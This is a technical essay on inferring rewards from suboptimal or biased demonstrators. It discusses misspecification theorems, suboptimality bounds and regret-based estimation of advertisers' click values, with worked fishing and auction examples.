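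This makes MaxEnt's score of 0.323 hard to explain. Kim and colleagues attribute it to fitting pooled data from poor demonstrators. That would explain why MaxEnt might rank "unknown" above multiplication, since four out of five demonstrators write "unknown" there, but not why it would rank division above multiplication, since nobody writes division on that line. A model that fitted the data from all five demonstrators well would give the correct call a probability of about one in five and division almost none. A low β is not an obvious cause either, because training can scale up the scores to compensate if they can take any size. The poor result may therefore reflect a problem in training the baseline and not the limits of the noise model.

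The feasible-set method also improved less with additional demonstrators than it could have. A scorer that always recognised the right call when it needed a tool some demonstrator knew, and guessed otherwise, would have a win rate of 0.6 with one demonstrator and 1.0 with five. The feasible-set method's win rate rose from 0.637 to 0.752. The highest possible win rate may be below 1.0, because the preprint in one place describes the flawed trace as having "at most one error". If the random draw can return the correct tool, about a fifth of the comparisons are ties, and no scorer can win more than 80 per cent.

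### Comparisons still to run

Three further runs would help identify the source of the gains. One would run MaxEnt in the grid with β set to 16 or fitted. Another would keep the selection rule but drop the bounds. A third would give MaxEnt the same baseline trace in the tool test. The preprint reports none of these, and it does not vary the bound of 0.1 in either experiment. No other group appears to have repeated the experiments.

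Kim and colleagues leave ranking methods out of the grid comparison. They say these methods perform worse than the other two, though they give no figures, and need a strict ordering of the demonstrations. Such an ordering is available when knowledge grows, since each demonstrator knows one more portal than the last.

They also cite but do not test Beliaev and Pedarsani's IRLEED. It would be a stronger comparison than a MaxEnt estimator with every β fixed at 1, but it would not necessarily perform best, because it relies on the demonstrators' biases cancelling out. In the tool test, four out of five demonstrators make the same mistake on every line, and 19 out of 20 do at each entrance in the one-portal design. Real demonstrators may share mistakes too, but an analyst will seldom have a baseline consisting of exactly those mistakes.

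## Demonstrators whose mistakes are systematic

Random mistakes tend to average out as an analyst collects more data, but systematic mistakes repeat. Suppose an angler called Fay can sell her catch to a dealer at the lake, who pays at once, or at the market in town, which pays later. Selling to the dealer is worth 0.4 to her, and selling at the market is worth 1.0, even after discounting for the delay. Fay always sells to the dealer because she finds quick money hard to resist. Let M be the value of selling at the market minus the value of selling to the dealer. A sale is worth between 0 and 1, so M can range from −1 to 1. Its true value is 0.6.

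Under the Boltzmann model with a positive β, Fay sells to the dealer with probability σ(−βM), which rises as M falls. The most likely value of M is therefore −1, at which the market is worthless. More data strengthen this conclusion. With β at 1, each sale to the dealer multiplies the odds of M = −0.6 against M = 0.6 by e^0.6, or 1.8. After eight sales, an analyst who started 99 per cent sure of the true value, 0.6, considers −0.6 more likely.

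A suboptimality bound of 0.6 does not rule out the true value of M. Fay loses M on every sale if the market is better and nothing if the dealer is better, so the bound only requires M to be at most 0.6. The remaining interval, [−1, 0.6], includes values for which either buyer is better, and watching her for longer would not show which one is.

Because Fay always makes the same choice, the upper end of the interval equals the declared bound. Whoever declared it must already have had some idea of how much better the market could be. Someone who shared Fay's preference for quick money might think she makes no mistakes and declare a bound of zero. That would exclude the true value and leave only rewards under which the dealer is at least as good as the market.

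### Which errors a noise model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which wrong assumptions about behaviour still lead to a usable reward. They treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The analyst assumes a function f, but the demonstrator follows another function g. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward R̂ that satisfies

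f(R̂) = g(R),

where R is the true reward. The model f is robust to g if R̂ and R are always equivalent. The definition also requires that f can reproduce every policy g produces, and that f would recover an equivalent reward if it were correct.

Skalse and Abate use two kinds of equivalence between rewards. Two rewards are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in the stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

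| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann | any behaviour in which the likeliest actions are the optimal ones | a wrong β |
| Entropy-regularised | a wrong entropy weight, and others with no simple description | a wrong entropy weight |

The Boltzmann model is the most robust to systematic mistakes. The dawdling angler's most likely actions, walking to the lake and staying there, are also the best ones, so the fitted reward should still favour them even though no single β explains his habits under the true reward. Strictly, the theorem requires him to take every action occasionally, and he never leaves the lake, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action he never takes as merely improbable. The theorem does not apply to Fay because her most likely action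 is the worse one.

The theorem applies to one observed policy. When one angler prefers the jetty and ten prefer the reeds, no single reward reproduces everyone's behaviour under the Boltzmann model with positive β, so the estimate can still be wrong even if a good demonstrator chooses correctly.

The entropy-regularised model, on which the MaxEnt estimator is based, is less tolerant because it assigns extra value to having more options. Suppose an angler chooses between a pond with one fishing spot and a lake with ten equally good ones. He follows the ordinary Boltzmann rule and picks the lake 60 per cent of the time because it is slightly better. With β at 1 and discounting ignored, the entropy-regularised model adds log 10, or 2.3, to the lake's value for its ten spots. To match the 60 per cent rate, the lake's estimated reward must then be 1.9 lower than the pond's. The estimate therefore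 ranks the pond above the lake, even though the angler's most likely choice is the better one.

A wrong β is harmless in this analysis because rescaling the reward compensates for it. The experiments in which overestimating β did harm are consistent with this, since they used limited data and averaged over many candidate rewards, whereas Skalse and Abate assume that the analyst knows the policy exactly. With several demonstrators, the ratios between their β values also matter, and rescaling the reward cannot correct errors in them.

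### A discount factor of 0.79 instead of 0.80

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that even a small error in either can make the inferred reward substantially wrong, whereas the 2022 paper suggests that a small error would presumably leave the optimal policies similar. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as potential-based shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if the rankings agree and 1 if they are opposite. They prove that, in any environment where actions affect the next state, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be as large as about 0.5 for an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor. The same holds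 for errors in the transition probabilities.

The angler in the car park shows how this happens. Suppose walking to the lake costs him 800, each period there pays 201, and leaving pays 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.80, walking to the lake and staying is worth

−800 + 0.80 × 201/0.20 = 4,

and waiting in the car park forever is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.79, the best he can do after walking is to leave again at once, which is worth −800 + 0.79 × 1,000 = −10. He therefore stays in the car park.

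The rewards are the original ones, 1 for each period at the lake, shaped with a potential of −1,000 there. With a discount factor of 0.80, the shaping terms cancel exactly. At 0.79, they leave a penalty of 10 each time the demonstrator arrives at the lake or stays there, which outweighs the reward of 1. An analyst who assumes 0.80 therefore infers a reward that makes staying in the car park best. Acting on it loses 4, the largest possible loss, because at 0.80 every policy that starts in the car park is worth between 0 and 4.

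A suboptimality bound is less sensitive to this error. For a demonstrator with a different discount factor and rewards between 0 and 1, Poiani and colleagues' formula gives a bound of 0.48 here, or 0.095 after scaling by 1 − γ. On that scale, the angler's gap is only about 0.0004, so the true reward easily stays in the set. But so do many other rewards, including ones that favour the car park.

The example requires large rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid such cases. An analyst who knew that only time at the lake could be rewarded would rule out a reward of 1,000 for leaving. But a false restriction excludes the true reward, just as a false bound does.

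Another theorem in the 2024 paper shows that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a small error in the reward, however small the error in the observed policy. At the lake with β at 5, an angler picks the jetty on 50.1 per cent of mornings if it is better by 0.001, and on 49.9 per cent if it is worse by 0.001. A tiny error in the frequencies turns one case into the other, and the distance between the two rewards is 1, because the measure ignores scale. But anyone who acts on the wrong reward loses only 0.001 per morning. The theorem is therefore less alarming than the result about discount factors, where a tiny error can lose all the available reward.

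### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, start from a similar worst case but reach a more optimistic conclusion. They measure how much the demonstrator differs from the assumed model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the model's. For any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any positive tolerance, they construct a demonstrator whose divergence from the model is below the tolerance in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half its largest possible value.

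In their illustration, actions lie between 0 and 1 and the reward has a single parameter θ. The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule unless θ is below 0.001, in which case actions in a narrow interval around the one observed action become a billion times as likely. If the interval is a trillionth wide, it contains about a thousandth of the total probability, so the divergence is only about 0.02. But the observed action is overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, while inference with the Boltzmann model may put θ near 1.

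Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator's bias has to fall on exactly the actions in the dataset. The observed action is also unrepresentative, because the demonstrator would choose it only one time in a thousand, even though it is the most likely action.

Their positive result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, for both the demonstrator and the model. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. With c for the smallest curvature, the expected squared error is then at most

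(2/c) × the average divergence over the states the demonstrator visits.

Anna, the angler, picks the jetty on 90 per cent of mornings, and a Boltzmann model with β = 5 predicts 92 per cent under the true reward. The divergence is 0.0038 and c is 0.17, so the formula limits the error in the jetty's advantage to 0.21. The actual error is 0.06. For Fay, with β = 1, the divergence is 1.04 and c is 0.20, so the formula limits the squared error to 10.6. This limit is uninformative because the squared error cannot exceed 4. Fay also violates the condition, because her choice does not respond to the reward at all.

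Hong and colleagues apply the theorem to demonstrators who are short-sighted or have false beliefs about the transition probabilities. In both cases, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the bias, so a small enough bias leads to a small error. The theorem doesn't cover the angler with a discount factor of 0.79, so his case doesn't contradict it. Potential-based shaping leaves his policy unchanged, so the log-probabilities are flat in that direction and c is zero. The theorem applies only if no change in the reward parameters leaves behaviour the same, which usually means describing the reward with a few well-chosen features. Skalse and Abate criticise the assumption that a unique reward fits best, and note that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong concavity usually holds.

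### Ten people landing a spacecraft

Hong and colleagues also tested their conclusion with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The analyst had to infer the pad's horizontal position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the middle. Because these mistakes were systematic, a model that assumes near-optimal play would tend to infer the wrong position.

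The researchers trained a policy to imitate the ten players' pooled trajectories and treated it as the true demonstrator. Their assumed model mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. As the imitation policy's share increased, both the model's divergence from the demonstrator and the error in the inferred reward fell. The results showed no sign that a small error in the model could cause a very large error in the reward.

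This is encouraging, but the design made success easier. Each improved model included more of the correct answer, until the model and the demonstrator were identical. A psychologist's model might fit people well in most situations and still misjudge how they handle gravity. The experiment also pooled ten people into one demonstrator, so it does not show what happens when people make different mistakes.

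The human policy also stayed fixed during the experiment, although players usually improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling human suboptimality assumes a fixed policy. Hong and colleagues simulated beginners by stopping an agent's training early, and found that the reward error grew with the divergence there too, but each simulated beginner stayed at one level of skill.

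### Learning more from a biased demonstrator

A mistake can be useful evidence if the analyst knows its cause. Suppose Fay values later payments at 30 per cent of their true worth. Her choice of 0.4 from the dealer shows only that 0.3 times the market's worth is below 0.4, which is true of any market worth up to 1. But she switches to the market once the dealer offers less than 0.3. An analyst who knows her bias divides that switching price by 0.3 and correctly infers that the market is worth 1.0, while one who assumes she is rational infers 0.3 and concludes that the dealer's usual 0.4 is better.

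The analyst can rank the options correctly without knowing the exact size of the bias. If he thinks she values later payments at half their worth, he infers 0.6, which is too low but still puts the market ahead. Any assumed weight below 0.75 gives the right ranking.

A rational Fay would have switched at 1.0 and revealed just as much. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that biased behaviour can sometimes reveal more than rational behaviour. In one simulation, a driver merges into traffic and the analyst must infer which of four rewards the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges the same way under all four. Drivers who plan only three or five steps ahead leave the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and merge otherwise.

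| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained about the reward | Cosine similarity of estimated and true reward | Normalised return from using the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The first measure comes from Bayesian inference and the other two from an approximate maximum-likelihood method. Identifying one of four equally likely rewards takes log 4, or 1.39, nats of information. The driver who plans three steps ahead provides half of that, as much as one yes-or-no answer, and the driver who plans seven steps ahead provides almost nothing. The differences in return are much smaller, so even a poor estimate of the reward was fairly useful for this task.

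Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of bias in 20 small random environments. Seven of the biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and Boltzmann noise, could make behaviour more informative about the reward than rational behaviour, given enough data and the right strength of bias. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems, rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while some irrational behaviour identifies it completely.

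All of this assumes that the analyst models the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, the results were sometimes worse than ignoring the demonstrations. Fay's case shows why. If M = 0.6 and M = −0.6 start out equally probable, eight sales to the dealer lead the Boltzmann model to lower the probability of the true value from 50 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But knowing the type of bias without its exact strength was often enough to do better than the Boltzmann model. In their tests, even a model that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness did better than the Boltzmann model.

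Inferring the reward still requires information about the bias. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns how behaviour relates to reward from examples that pair the two, so nobody has to specify a model of behaviour. With enough data, it approaches the best possible inference, provided the people it is used on behave the same way as those in the examples. At the lake, this would mean collecting sales by people whose true valuation of the market is known.

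Chan and colleagues doubt that researchers can collect such examples reliably from people. An experimenter has to infer a person's true reward from what the person does or says, and would not notice a wrong assumption about bias at that stage. For this reason, they simulated all their demonstrators.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) takes a more modest approach to comparisons between language model outputs, adjusting β so that judgements that probably reflect a bias count for less. The paper suggests the idea could extend to demonstrations. For Fay, this would mean a β near zero whenever she chooses between money now and money later. Her sales would then have almost no effect on the estimate, so M would remain unknown instead of being estimated wrongly.

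### When a bound is too tight

The case for suboptimality bounds assumes that the bounds are true. The jetty is better by 0.5, and Ben, the angler, picks it on only 20 per cent of mornings, so his true gap is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If someone overrates him and declares a bound of 0.05, the jetty's inferred advantage D can be at most 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625, an eighth of its true value.

The table pairs different bounds for Ben with Anna's true bound of 0.1. The last column gives the spot a cautious analyst would choose, which is the one with the smaller worst-case loss.

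| Bound declared for Ben | Interval for D | Contains the true value, 0.5? | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | [−0.11, 1] | yes | jetty |
| 0.4 | [−0.11, 0.5] | yes | jetty |
| 0.2 | [−0.11, 0.25] | no | jetty |
| 0.05 | [−0.11, 0.0625] | no | reeds |
| 0 | [0, 0] | no | either |

A bound of 0.8 adds nothing to Anna's. Any bound below 0.4 excludes the true value, but the cautious choice remains correct until the bound falls below 0.089, so moderately understating Ben's gap does not harm this decision. With a bound of 0.05, the analyst fishes from the reeds and loses 0.5 every morning. Averaging the rewards in the interval leads to the same mistake, because its midpoint is −0.02.

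Because suboptimality bounds are combined by intersection, a single false bound always removes the true reward, and no number of true bounds can restore it. Suppose ten anglers like Anna share the lake with one who always picks the reeds. If the analyst assigns him a bound of 0.05, D can never exceed 0.05, however many more good anglers join. A Boltzmann model with β = 5 for the good anglers and β = 1 for him is also wrong about him, but its estimate only falls from 0.44 to 0.41. The noise model goes wrong when misjudged demonstrators outweigh the others.

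This makes large groups risky. If each bound independently has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all 20 bounds in a group are true is only 36 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole group, the analyst would need to be 99.7 per cent sure of each bound. If the errors are not independent, the chance that at least one bound is false can be lower or higher, but a judge who shares the demonstrators' bias may understate all their gaps at once.

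### Contradictions that leave no trace

Suboptimality bounds alone never rule out every reward, even when they are false, because every demonstrator has a gap of zero under a constant reward. Suppose an analyst declares two anglers optimal, although one always picks the jetty and the other always picks the reeds. The first bound requires D ≥ 0 and the second requires D ≤ 0, so only the constant reward is feasible, and a solver returns it without an error.

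The analyst could treat such a collapse as a warning, but the two spots might really be equally good. With Ben's bound at 0.05, the interval narrows without collapsing, as it would if Ben had supplied valuable information.

An analyst can sometimes detect the error by adding constraints on how much one demonstrator outperforms another. Kim and colleagues propose these performance-gap constraints to exclude uninformative rewards, and their guarantee assumes that some reward remains feasible. Suppose the analyst knows that Anna outperforms Ben by at least 0.3 (her actual lead is 0.35). Then 0.7D ≥ 0.3, so D is at least 0.43. This contradicts the upper limit of 0.0625, so the solver reports that no reward satisfies all the constraints.

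The comparison contradicts Ben's false bound only if Anna's known lead is large enough. A lead of 0.04 would require only D ≥ 0.057, which is compatible with that bound. The remaining interval, [0.057, 0.0625], looks like a precise estimate but is far too low. An empty set does not show which statement is false, because the bound for Ben might be wrong or Anna's lead might be smaller than the analyst thinks.

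The margin against untried actions is less useful as a check. Even if the lake also had an untried pier, the analyst could satisfy the margin by giving the pier a low reward, and would not discover that Ben's bound is false.

### Softer bounds and looser bounds

In the penalised algorithm that Kim and colleagues use for large problems, a false bound adds a penalty to the true reward, weighted by λ₁, instead of excluding it. For Anna and Ben with a random baseline and Ben's bound at 0.05, the estimate of D is 0.14 when λ₁ is 1 and 0.84 when λ₁ is 0.1. A weight of about 0.18 would give the true value, but the analyst would need to know how wrong the bound is to find that weight.

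The size of the violation does not distinguish a true bound from a false one either. With λ₁ at 1, Ben exceeds his bound by 0.0625 whether the analyst declares the true 0.4 or the false 0.05, because in both cases the algorithm raises D until the penalty for going further outweighs the gain. The advice to monitor training while tightening unknown bounds is therefore hard to follow here. Validation would have to rely on outside information, such as a known correct answer or a reliable comparison between demonstrators.

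Penalties let the majority outweigh one false bound, but the majority can outweigh a true bound in the same way. For example, Anna and the ten anglers who always pick the reeds might each have a bound of 1. With hard limits, Anna's bound keeps D above −0.11 whatever the others do. With penalties, her excess is only one of the eleven being averaged, while the random baseline pushes the reward towards the reeds. The estimate is −0.40 when λ₁ is 10, close to the MaxEnt estimator's −0.42, and it reaches −1 when λ₁ is 1.

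Another remedy is to loosen every bound by the same amount. Adding 0.35 raises Ben's false bound from 0.05 to the correct 0.4, but it also raises Anna's from 0.1 to 0.45. The interval becomes [−0.5, 0.5], which contains the true value but no longer favours either spot.

An analyst might instead loosen the constraints only as much as needed to make them compatible. With bounds alone, no loosening is ever needed, because the constant reward already fits. If the analyst also knows that Anna leads Ben by at least 0.3, the constraints must be loosened by 0.29, which leaves D = 0.43 as the only possible value. This is close to the truth and leads to the right choice, but it excludes 0.5 because the loosening stops as soon as any reward fits.

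If the analyst suspects that at most one bound is false, he can keep every reward that violates no more than one. With ten anglers like Anna, plus Ben's false bound, this gives [−0.11, 1], the same interval the ten good anglers would give on their own. With only Anna and Ben, it gives [−0.25, 1], because either bound might be the false one. The method keeps only conclusions that hold whichever bound is dropped. Ben's true bound of 0.4 would also be lost, because no other angler limits how much better the jetty can be.

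## Bidders in advertising auctions: estimating values and regret together

The suboptimality bounds in the earlier examples mostly came from someone who already knew the demonstrators. Without such a person, an analyst can sometimes work out from the data how large a shortfall each candidate reward would imply. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) do this for advertisers who bid for places next to search results.

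Each search triggers an auction. The search engine multiplies each bid by a score for the advertiser, ranks the ads by the result, and charges only for clicks. A click costs the lowest bid that would have kept the ad in its place. A lower place may be much cheaper, so an advertiser can gain by bidding less than a click is worth to it. Values therefore can't be read directly from bids. Earlier studies inferred the values by assuming that every advertiser had found the best response to its competitors. Nekipelov and colleagues consider this unrealistic in a market where new campaigns start every day. They assume only that advertisers learn to bid reasonably well.

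### Regret and the best fixed bid

If a click is worth w to an advertiser, the advertiser's profit is w times the number of clicks, minus the cost. Its regret is the average profit it would have made with the best single bid, held for the whole period, minus the average profit it made. The calculation holds competitors' bids fixed, so it ignores how they might have reacted to a different bid.

Regret resembles the suboptimality gap, but it is measured against the best fixed bid instead of the best policy, which could change the bid whenever competition changed. Over a given period, regret is therefore never larger than the gap. It is negative for an advertiser who adjusts its bids and does better than any fixed bid would have.

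For a fixed bid b, let ΔP(b) be the extra clicks it would have brought and ΔC(b) the extra cost. Either can be negative. An advertiser whose regret is at most ρ satisfies

w ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ρ for every bid b.

The search engine can calculate ΔP and ΔC from its auction records, which leaves two unknowns, w and ρ. Each alternative bid gives a linear inequality that restricts the pair (w, ρ) to one side of a straight line. The pairs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex set, and for any given ρ the possible values of a click form an interval.

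### A shop that tries three bids

Suppose a fishing-tackle shop tries three bids over 16 hours, while its competitors' bids stay the same.

| Bid | Hours in use | Clicks per hour | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 5 | 6 | $5 |
| $1.40 | 8 | 11 | $13 |
| $1.80 | 3 | 14 | $21 |

On average, the shop gets 10 clicks an hour and pays $12 for them. Bidding $1.00 throughout would have brought 4 fewer clicks and saved $7, so −4w ≤ −7 + ρ, and w is at least (7 − ρ)/4. Bidding $1.40 throughout would have brought 1 more click for $1 more, so w is at most 1 + ρ. Bidding $1.80 throughout would have brought 4 more clicks for $9 more, so w is at most (9 + ρ)/4.

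| Regret allowed per hour | Lower limit, from $1.00 | Upper limit, from $1.40 | Upper limit, from $1.80 | Possible values of a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $1.63 | $1.50 | $2.38 | none |
| $0.60 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $2.40 | $1.60 |
| $1.00 | $1.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $1.50 to $2.00 |
| $2.00 | $1.25 | $3.00 | $2.75 | $1.25 to $2.75 |
| $3.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 to $3.00 |

The analyst can draw up this table without declaring a suboptimality bound. It shows how much regret each value implies, so a reader who finds a regret of $2 an hour implausible can discard the last two rows. If the analyst needs a single estimate, the value with the smallest regret is $1.60, at $0.60 an hour. But that is only the least regret the shop can have had. If a click is really worth $2.50, the shop's regret was $1.50 an hour. The smallest possible regret therefore can't serve as a suboptimality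 bound, which has to be an upper limit on the shortfall.

Even the floor depends on knowing what clicks cost. No single value per click can make all three bids equally profitable, because extra clicks cost more at higher bids. The set therefore contains no degenerate reward, and the known costs also fix the reward's scale in dollars. At the lake, a constant reward would always have the smallest gaps. To rule that out, an analyst would need something like a known jetty fee that varied from day to day.

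### Nine accounts on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues analysed nine advertising accounts on the search engine Bing over one week. All nine were in the same industry and changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, which suggests that software was doing the bidding. An account contains many listings, each an ad with its own bid. The researchers analysed each listing separately and assumed that the value of a click stayed the same all week.

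The researchers calculated the clicks and costs for every possible bid in whole cents. With a sample of N auctions and mild smoothness conditions, the error in the estimated set shrinks roughly as N^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many auctions. The error shrinks almost as fast as it does in an earlier method that assumed best responses. A larger sample makes the estimated edges of the set more precise, but the set still contains a range of values.

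Nekipelov and colleagues chose the value with the smallest relative regret for each listing. Relative regret is regret as a share of the profit from the best fixed bid, which allows comparison between listings with different amounts of money at stake. On almost 30 per cent of the listings in an account, this share was below 0.0001 or negative. On the rest, it was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 0.4. Setting a bound of 0.1 in advance for every listing would therefore have ruled out every possible value for about half of them. The average bid was about 60 per cent of the estimated value, and listings with more regret bid slightly further below it.

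The paper interprets the listings with almost no regret as stable and the others as still learning. At one point it puts the stable share at half, which doesn't match its own figure of 30 per cent. One week of data isn't enough to distinguish an advertiser who is still learning from one who keeps making the same mistake.

Using relative regret can greatly change the estimated value. For the tackle shop, raising the estimate from $1.60 to $2.67 increases regret from $0.60 to $1.67 an hour. But the profit from the best fixed bid rises by a larger proportion, so relative regret falls from 13 to 10 per cent and the rule gives $2.67. The shop's average bid of $1.35 is 84 per cent of the first estimate and 51 per cent of the second, so an analyst could conclude that it bids either slightly or far below its value. The figure of 60 per cent for the Bing advertisers depends on the same choice.

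### Tests with known values

Nobody outside the companies knew what a click was worth to the Bing advertisers, so researchers could not check the study's estimates against the true values. Nisan and Noti (2016) could check theirs in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* because they had assigned the values themselves. In their experiment, 120 people played in groups of five, and a click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. Half the groups used the second-price rule described above, and the other half used the VCG payment rule, under which bidding one's true value is always best.

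In the second half of the game, players with the highest value lost less than 6 per cent of the profit they could have made with the best fixed bid, while those with the lowest value lost more than half. The low-value players kept bidding for top places that weren't worth the price to them. In the second-price auctions, the smallest-regret method overestimated these players' values by 37 per cent on average, because their bids would have made sense if their values were higher.

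A follow-up paper, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017), replaced the single best value with a weighted average of all values. The weights are exp(−κ × regret), like the exponential prior that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf put on the shortfall. For the tackle shop, the average would be above $1.60, because regret rises four times as fast below that value as just above it.

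The table shows the root-mean-square error in coins and the share of estimates within 6 coins of the truth. As a simple benchmark, the last row shows the results of guessing 30.5 coins for everyone, the middle of the range the regret methods searched.

| Method | Error, second-price | Error, VCG | Within 6 coins, second-price | Within 6 coins, VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming equilibrium | 9.73 or 9.87 | 6.46 | 48% or 42% | 62% |
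| Smallest relative regret | 11.06 | 7.15 | 43% | 57% |
| Smallest regret in coins | 8.02 | 6.26 | 57% | 63% |
| Weighted average | 5.09 | 4.22 | 82% | 82% |
| Same guess for everyone | 8.85 | 8.85 | 40% | 40% |

In the second-price auctions, the rule from the Bing study and both equilibrium methods had larger errors than the uniform guess. The weighted average was clearly better. It still requires the analyst to choose a parameter, κ, which Nisan and Noti set so that extra regret of about 3 per cent of a typical profit makes behaviour e times less likely. The method kept its advantage over a wide range of κ. But in simple two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, combining both players' data made the smallest-regret method more accurate than the weighted average.

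These players were amateurs with 25 minutes of practice, so professional bidding software may well behave differently. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, again used Bing data, this time covering several thousand bidders over two weeks. They also lacked the bidders' true values, so they tested predictions of future bids instead. Their model estimates each bidder's value with the weighted average and assumes that the bidder keeps adjusting its bid in the direction that would have raised its profit.

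When conditions stayed similar, the model's average error was 12.0 per cent, slightly worse than the 10.4 per cent of the best forecast based only on past bids. When bids were much higher in the test period than in the training period, the model's error was 16.5 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent for the best forecast based only on past bids. A model in which bidders always choose the best response to the previous hour did worse in both cases, with errors of 27.4 and 19.7 per cent.

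Adding a term for how visible the ad is reduced the median error from 9.3 to 7.8 per cent under similar conditions. Advertisers may therefore also pay to be seen, and not only for clicks. Some of what looks like regret would then be a preference that the model leaves out. The Bing study is open to this error because it allowed only one unknown number per bidder, the restriction that let it estimate values and regret together.

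### Other ways to obtain a bound

An analyst who knows which learning algorithm a bidder uses can calculate a ceiling on its regret. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews several such guarantees. One algorithm, exponential weights, gives each bid a probability that grows with the profit it would have earned so far. With k possible bids, n rounds, profits between 0 and h per round, and a suitable learning rate, its expected regret is at most

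2h √(log k / n).

With 60 possible bids and one round an hour for a week, the guaranteed bound on regret is 0.31h. Lowering it to 0.05h would take 39 weeks. The bound holds whatever the competitors do, so actual regret will often be much lower, but an analyst who wants a guarantee has to use the bound.

Kim and colleagues advise tightening unknown bounds gradually. For the tackle shop, the natural place to stop is $0.60, because no value is possible below that bound. Suboptimality bounds alone give no such stopping point, because they never exclude the constant reward. When several demonstrators share a reward, the analyst also has to decide whose bound to tighten.

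Knowing how demonstrators compare can also give a lower bound on how much one of them loses. For example, if we know that Anna leads Ben by 0.3, then Ben loses at least 0.34, but this doesn't show that an upper bound of 0.4 is high enough.

Economists who study consumers have used a similar floor since the 1970s. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on basket A in a week when basket B would have cost $9. The next week, prices change, and she spends $10 on B when A would have cost $9.50. If she prefers more to less, her first choice implies that she likes A better and her second implies that she likes B better, so no consistent preference explains both.

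Afriat's efficiency index measures how much waste an analyst must allow before such contradictions disappear. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) explains that at an efficiency level of 0.95, a choice shows a preference only over baskets that cost less than 95 per cent as much as the chosen one, as if the shopper had thrown away 5 per cent of her budget. Her second choice no longer shows that she prefers B, because A would have saved her only 5 per cent. The index is the highest level at which the choices are consistent, here 0.95. According to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), it is by far the most widely used measure of how rational a set of choices is.

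The index and the smallest regret both measure the least waste that could explain the data. The assumption that the shopper prefers more to less plays the same role as the known cost of clicks. Without that assumption, she could be indifferent between all baskets, and no choice would be a mistake. The index allows a wider range of preferences because it doesn't reduce them to one unknown number.

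The index also treats a single bad choice more severely than regret does. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) points out that the index depends on the period with the largest share of waste, whereas regret averages over all periods. The paper also describes a version that divides total waste by total spending, which is closer to regret. But in either version, a shopper observed for only one week appears to waste nothing, however carelessly she shops, because it takes at least two choices to reveal an inconsistency.
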